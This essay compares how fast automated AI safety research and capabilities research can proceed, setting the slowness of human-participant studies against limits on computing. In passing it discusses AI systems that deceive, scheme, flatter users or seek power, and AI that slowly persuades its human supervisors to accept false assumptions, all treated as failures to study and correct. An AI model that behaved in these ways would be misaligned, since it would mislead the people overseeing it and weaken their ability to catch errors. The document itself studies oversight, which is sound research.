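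In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. A slowdown that long would leave time for several 18-month trials in a row, although Lifland wants it mainly to give researchers time to learn how to align superintelligent AI.

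## Do human studies delay safety research more than computing limits delay capabilities research?

A long human study delays its own project far more than computing limits delay a typical capabilities project, and automation increases the difference. But most safety research doesn't need a long human study. The delay to the whole field depends on whether other work has to wait for these studies' results.

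### How computing slows capabilities research

Capabilities researchers may have to queue for chips that other experiments are using, and then wait for their own experiment to run. Adding chips shortens the queue more than the running time, because many training steps need the results of earlier steps.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, attributes part of the limit on AI research to this serial depth. More computing lets a company run more streams of experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each stream. Trammell compares the problem to a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator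 of the production line would let them test many ideas in parallel. Trammell argues that whether automated research keeps accelerating will depend partly on how fast such tools improve, and that researchers have barely studied this rate.

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers, who imagined a company in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast. They guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Small experiments would speed up the most, since most of the time goes into writing the code. Large experiments would speed up less, and small ones cannot always replace them. One interviewee said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another said that experiments were already waiting for chips, in which case extra researchers would mainly lengthen the queue. The sample was small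 and came from Forethought's own networks, and the interviewees probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues.

Labour can also reduce the computing a project needs. AI researchers could watch every run, stop failures early and avoid experiments that answer the wrong question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended research tasks such as selecting training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts. A human expert or an AI model proposed each experiment, and the same coding agent always carried it out, on a single chip and with at most 40 hours of computing. Using the same agent kept differences in programming ability from affecting the comparison.

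Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn measured serial computing, so an efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score in half the running time on the same chip. They point out that a larger cluster would not have the same effect, because it allows more experiments in each round but does not add rounds of learning from the results.

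The tasks favoured AI. Scoring typically took less than ten minutes, and frontier projects use far more than one chip. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. Models might save much less computing on a project that needs a new idea or a very large training run.

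### What automation has achieved so far

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its research staff. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing than in 2025. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. People are still a limit too, since over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

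A second OpenAI report, from November, estimates how often agents finish delegated tasks without intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate between March and October rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers delegating more suitable tasks. Performance also varies by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

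These figures describe the labour in research, which could speed up a lot without speeding up research much overall. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the overall pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

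Computing limits had not stopped automation from speeding up capabilities research by late 2026. The size of the speedup is less certain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

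### Comparing a capabilities project with a human study

Take a hypothetical capabilities project with 6 weeks of labour and 2 weeks of computing. If labour becomes ten times faster, the project takes

6/10 + 2 = 2.6 weeks

instead of 8. The 44-week human study from earlier falls to 34.1 weeks. Before automation, researchers could complete 5.5 capabilities projects, one after another, in the time of one human study. Afterwards they could complete about 13.

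Whether the gap widens depends only on how much of each project is labour. If labour makes up a share *a* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the fraction of the original time that remains is

*r* = 1 − *a*(1 − 1/*s*)

Labour takes up 75% of the time in the capabilities project and 25% in the human study. If labour becomes 10 times faster (*s* = 10), the project takes 32.5% of its original time (*r* = 0.325) and the study takes 77.5% (*r* = 0.775). The gap would stay the same only if labour were also 25% of the capabilities project and computing took up the other 75%.

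METR's estimate roughly indicates how far this may already have gone. An 8-week project that became 1.9 times faster would take 4.2 weeks. If computing still took 2 of those weeks, the labour would have to be about 2.7 times faster. The same speedup in labour would shorten the human study to about 37 weeks, enough time for nearly nine projects. But METR measured progress on benchmarks, which may not match the speed of individual projects.

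The next table varies the assumptions, but labour becomes ten times faster in every row. Each row below the base case changes one other assumption, except the last, which combines a one-session human study with faster paperwork.

| Assumption | Capabilities project (weeks) | Human study (weeks) | Projects per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 8 → 2.6 | 44 → 34.1 | 5.5 → 13.1 |
| Better experiments need 2.3 times less computing | 8 → 1.5 | 44 → 34.1 | 5.5 → 23.2 |
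| Queues double the computing time | 8 → 4.6 | 44 → 34.1 | 5.5 → 7.4 |
| Computing takes 12 weeks | 18 → 12.6 | 44 → 34.1 | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| Project includes a 4-week test with users | 12 → 6.6 | 44 → 34.1 | 3.7 → 5.2 |
| Ethics review and recruitment also get faster | 8 → 2.6 | 44 → 27.1 | 5.5 → 10.4 |
| Human study has one session and faster paperwork | 8 → 2.6 | 20 → 3.1 | 2.5 → 1.2 |

Ten times as much labour could produce many more ideas that compete for the same chips, and the longer queues could offset much of the advantage from faster labour. In the base case, the gap would stop widening only if the wait for computing rose from 2 weeks to about 5.6 weeks. That could happen at a company whose chips are already fully booked. However, companies could buy more chips, and one of Forethought's interviewees expected them to use their AI workers to earn the money to do so.

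The gap hardly changes if each project includes a 12-week training run. A few such runs may set the pace at which new generations of models appear, even if researchers test hundreds of smaller ideas in between. The base case therefore exaggerates the gap when progress is measured in generations of models rather than individual improvements. It also leaves out the possibility that the small experiments make each large run more productive.

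Some capabilities research also has to wait for real-world results. Another of Forethought's interviewees mentioned robotics, where researchers are short of real-world data, and the control of fusion reactors. A company that wants to check whether a chatbot remains useful for six months has to watch people use it for that long, unless an early measure predicts the result.

But capabilities researchers can often work on something else when one project is delayed. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI reports that other models used about 85% of the freed computing, so it could still make progress on those. A safety researcher who needs to know whether doctors lose skill cannot find out by switching to a different question that takes less time to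 study.

The gap is smaller in the last row of the table. Labour and paperwork take up most of the time in a single-session human study, so automation could speed it up more than the capabilities project. Studies of whether people accept a wrong answer, or can tell which of two AI debaters is right, need not fall far behind capabilities research.

### Most safety research does not wait for people

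Many kinds of safety research study the AI system itself and need no human participants. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, or train them to behave better and measure the result. AI agents can do much of this work as fast as computing power allows.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes automated research on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The search lasted up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

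The study also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it. Still, two days is less time than even the automated capabilities project takes in the base case.

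In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version reached 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result gives hope that one generation of AI can help align the next, although the audit covered only the same ten failures.

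Harder failures will take longer to study. Some may appear only when an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. The paper warns that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. AI labour does not remove this delay, which occurs even without human participants. But a run of several days is still much shorter than a human trial of several months.

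Some research on sycophancy is fast and some is slow. Within two days, the agents could reduce a model's tendency to agree with its users, because the tests scored the model's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had to run a three-week trial to learn how sycophancy affects people's satisfaction with their social lives. A company can reduce sycophancy without waiting for such a trial, but it needs the human evidence to decide how far to go when users also like something about the sycophantic version.

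### When could a human study hold up everything else?

The number of long human studies matters less than whether they are on the critical path. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects in parallel. Nineteen take 3 weeks each, and the other is a human study that takes 34 weeks. If the company doesn't need the human study to decide whether to release its model, it can decide after 3 weeks, but otherwise it has to wait 34.

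Research on the people who supervise AI is the clearest candidate for work that determines how long safety research takes overall. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, AI agents gradually take over the research, while humans evaluate the results and decide where to put resources. If a year of this work makes the humans worse at finding errors, their approval of the next agent becomes less reliable. Slow persuasion could have a similar effect, since someone who discusses research with the same AI system every day may come to accept mistaken assumptions in its answers.

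Supervision on this scale is recent. OpenAI says that before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By October, according to The Rundown AI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. By early December, OpenAI's researchers had therefore worked at this intensity for about six months at most, so they could not yet provide evidence about the effects of a year of it.

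A company may not need a long trial of skill loss to decide whether its reviewers are good enough today. It could plant known errors in AI-written reports every month and count how many the reviewers find. Each test would take an afternoon, and the company could retrain or replace reviewers whose scores fell. It could then manage most of the danger from skill loss without the trial. The trial would still help the company plan, because replacements could take years to train and it would want to know early if it was going to need them.

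Planted errors are a poor test for slow persuasion because the person who writes the test has to recognise the errors. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about mistakes that human judgement systematically misses. If the whole team has absorbed the same false assumption from its AI systems, nobody will plant an error that exposes it. Reviewers who had spent the year working without AI might notice the assumption. A company that wanted such a group next December would have to set it up now and accept that its members would get less done.

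A human study is on the critical path if a company relies on human judgement for its final safety decision, cannot test that judgement directly and expects long use of AI to change it. Companies could avoid this problem with a method of checking AI systems that relies less on human judgement, but nobody has yet shown that such a method works for the hardest questions.

### Are gradual harms to users urgent?

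People who worry mainly about AI escaping human control can accept that long studies are slow and still give them low priority, because gradual harms usually leave time for correction. A doctor who has lost some skill can practise again, and a company can change a chatbot that makes people dependent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment offers no such safe way to learn from mistakes, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. On this view, a year's delay in discovering scheming could be catastrophic, and so matters more than the same delay in discovering dependence.

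Others would reply that today's products can already cause gradual harms, which can affect very many people before a study is finished. These harms may also be harder to reverse than they seem. If hospitals train fewer doctors because AI does part of the work, practice will not quickly make up for the doctors who were never trained. People who have become worse at judging AI also vote on AI laws, write the rules and supervise the systems, so gradual harm could make a sudden disaster more likely.

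Much of this disagreement is about whether the harms reverse, which follow-up studies can measure. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no evidence of deskilling after doctors stopped using AI. This supports those who are less worried, at least about the skill of spotting growths on a screen. There is much less evidence about broader kinds of judgement.

Which research to prioritise also matters less when AI does most of the labour. A long human study needs participants and calendar time but very little of the computing that research on scheming uses, so a company could run both. If gradual harms turn out to matter, researchers cannot make up for a late start by assigning more AI labour, so there is a good case for starting some slow studies even if they are less important on average.

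### Other reasons why automated safety research may be slow

Much of safety research would go no faster even if a year-long trial could finish overnight, because the work would still be hard to check, as Bowkis and colleagues describe. Alignment research contains many tasks with no clear standard of success, and they think human judgement is systematically flawed on those tasks.

One such task is combining evidence. Suppose two tests each miss a scheming AI 10% of the time. Both will miss it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail in the same cases. Researchers who wrongly assumed independence could therefore underestimate the chance of both tests missing it by a factor of ten, even if they were right about each test's error rate. Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make this problem worse, because copies of the same model share their training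 and are likely to make related mistakes.

Human studies such as trials of doctors are slow, but anyone can understand a fall in detection from 28% to 22%, and statisticians have standard ways of calculating how uncertain it is. Research on scheming, by contrast, can produce results in hours that experts then argue about for months. Extra AI labour could even prolong these arguments by giving the experts more to read.

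Some experimental evidence suggests that unclear goals slow automated research. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and told models only that a hidden score existed. The computing efficiency of two Claude models fell to 49% and 40% of its normal level. At the recent rate of progress, a fall by half is equivalent to losing about three months of model development. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the models still had a fixed target, which a researcher studying a new kind of misalignment may not have.

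Checking results is also hard in capabilities research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because the difficulty could slow capabilities too and companies will have commercial reasons to solve it. But Carlsmith warns that mistakes may matter less in other fields, and that AI may automate capabilities research well before it automates science in general. Little time might then be left for alignment when better ways of checking arrive from other fields.

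The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* offers a separate explanation for slow progress, which is that institutions lack capacity. It criticises what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment, which assumes that better AI will raise the productivity of alignment research as fast as it raises the risks. The lack of capacity also slows human studies. In the 44-week example, a well-prepared organisation could remove most of the 9 weeks taken by ethics review and recruitment, but not the time needed for exposure and follow-up.

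These explanations apply to different questions. The main obstacle to finding out whether an AI system is scheming is probably the difficulty of checking, and shorter human studies would barely help. Once an organisation is prepared, the exposure period is the main obstacle to learning whether people lose skills or become dependent. A study of how AI affects its own supervisors could face every obstacle, because it takes a year, needs an AI company's cooperation, and has to measure errors that the supervisors may not recognise.

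### How many studies would fit into six to twelve months?

According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. They base this on the big version of the case for automated alignment, which the paper rejects. A period that short would leave time for few long human studies that build on one another.

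| Work done one after another | In 6 months (26 weeks) | In 12 months (52 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities project, 2.6 weeks | 10 | 20 |
| One-session human study, 3.1 weeks | 8 | 16 |
| Four-week trial with fast preparation and analysis, 7.1 weeks | 3 | 7 |
| Human study with faster labour only, 34.1 weeks | 0 | 1 |
| Human study with faster paperwork too, 27.1 weeks | 0 | 1 |
| Trial of skill loss, 18 months | 0 | 0 |

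Even with faster paperwork, two of the longer human studies run one after the other would take 54.2 weeks, about two weeks more than 12 months. If preparation and analysis took no time, each study would take 24 weeks, so one would fit into 6 months and two into 12. Two studies are enough to find a harm and test one remedy, but not to test another if the first fails.

Running many studies at the same time would only partly help. A company that tested fifty possible harms at once would know after 27 weeks which were real. It would then have only about 25 weeks of a 12-month period left to act, which is too short for another study of the same length.

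In a longer period, such as three years, five of the 27.1-week studies could follow one another. Four-week trials are useful even in the shorter periods, since seven in a row would allow researchers to improve a chatbot several times. But these trials would miss any harm that takes longer than a month to appear.

Starting studies before the critical period would also help. A chain of three 27.1-week studies takes about 81 weeks, so it would have to begin at least 29 weeks before a 12-month period to finish within it. An 18-month trial of skill loss would have to begin 6 months before a 12-month period, or a year before a 6-month one. Nobody knows when such a period would start, so researchers would have to begin without knowing whether they were early or late.
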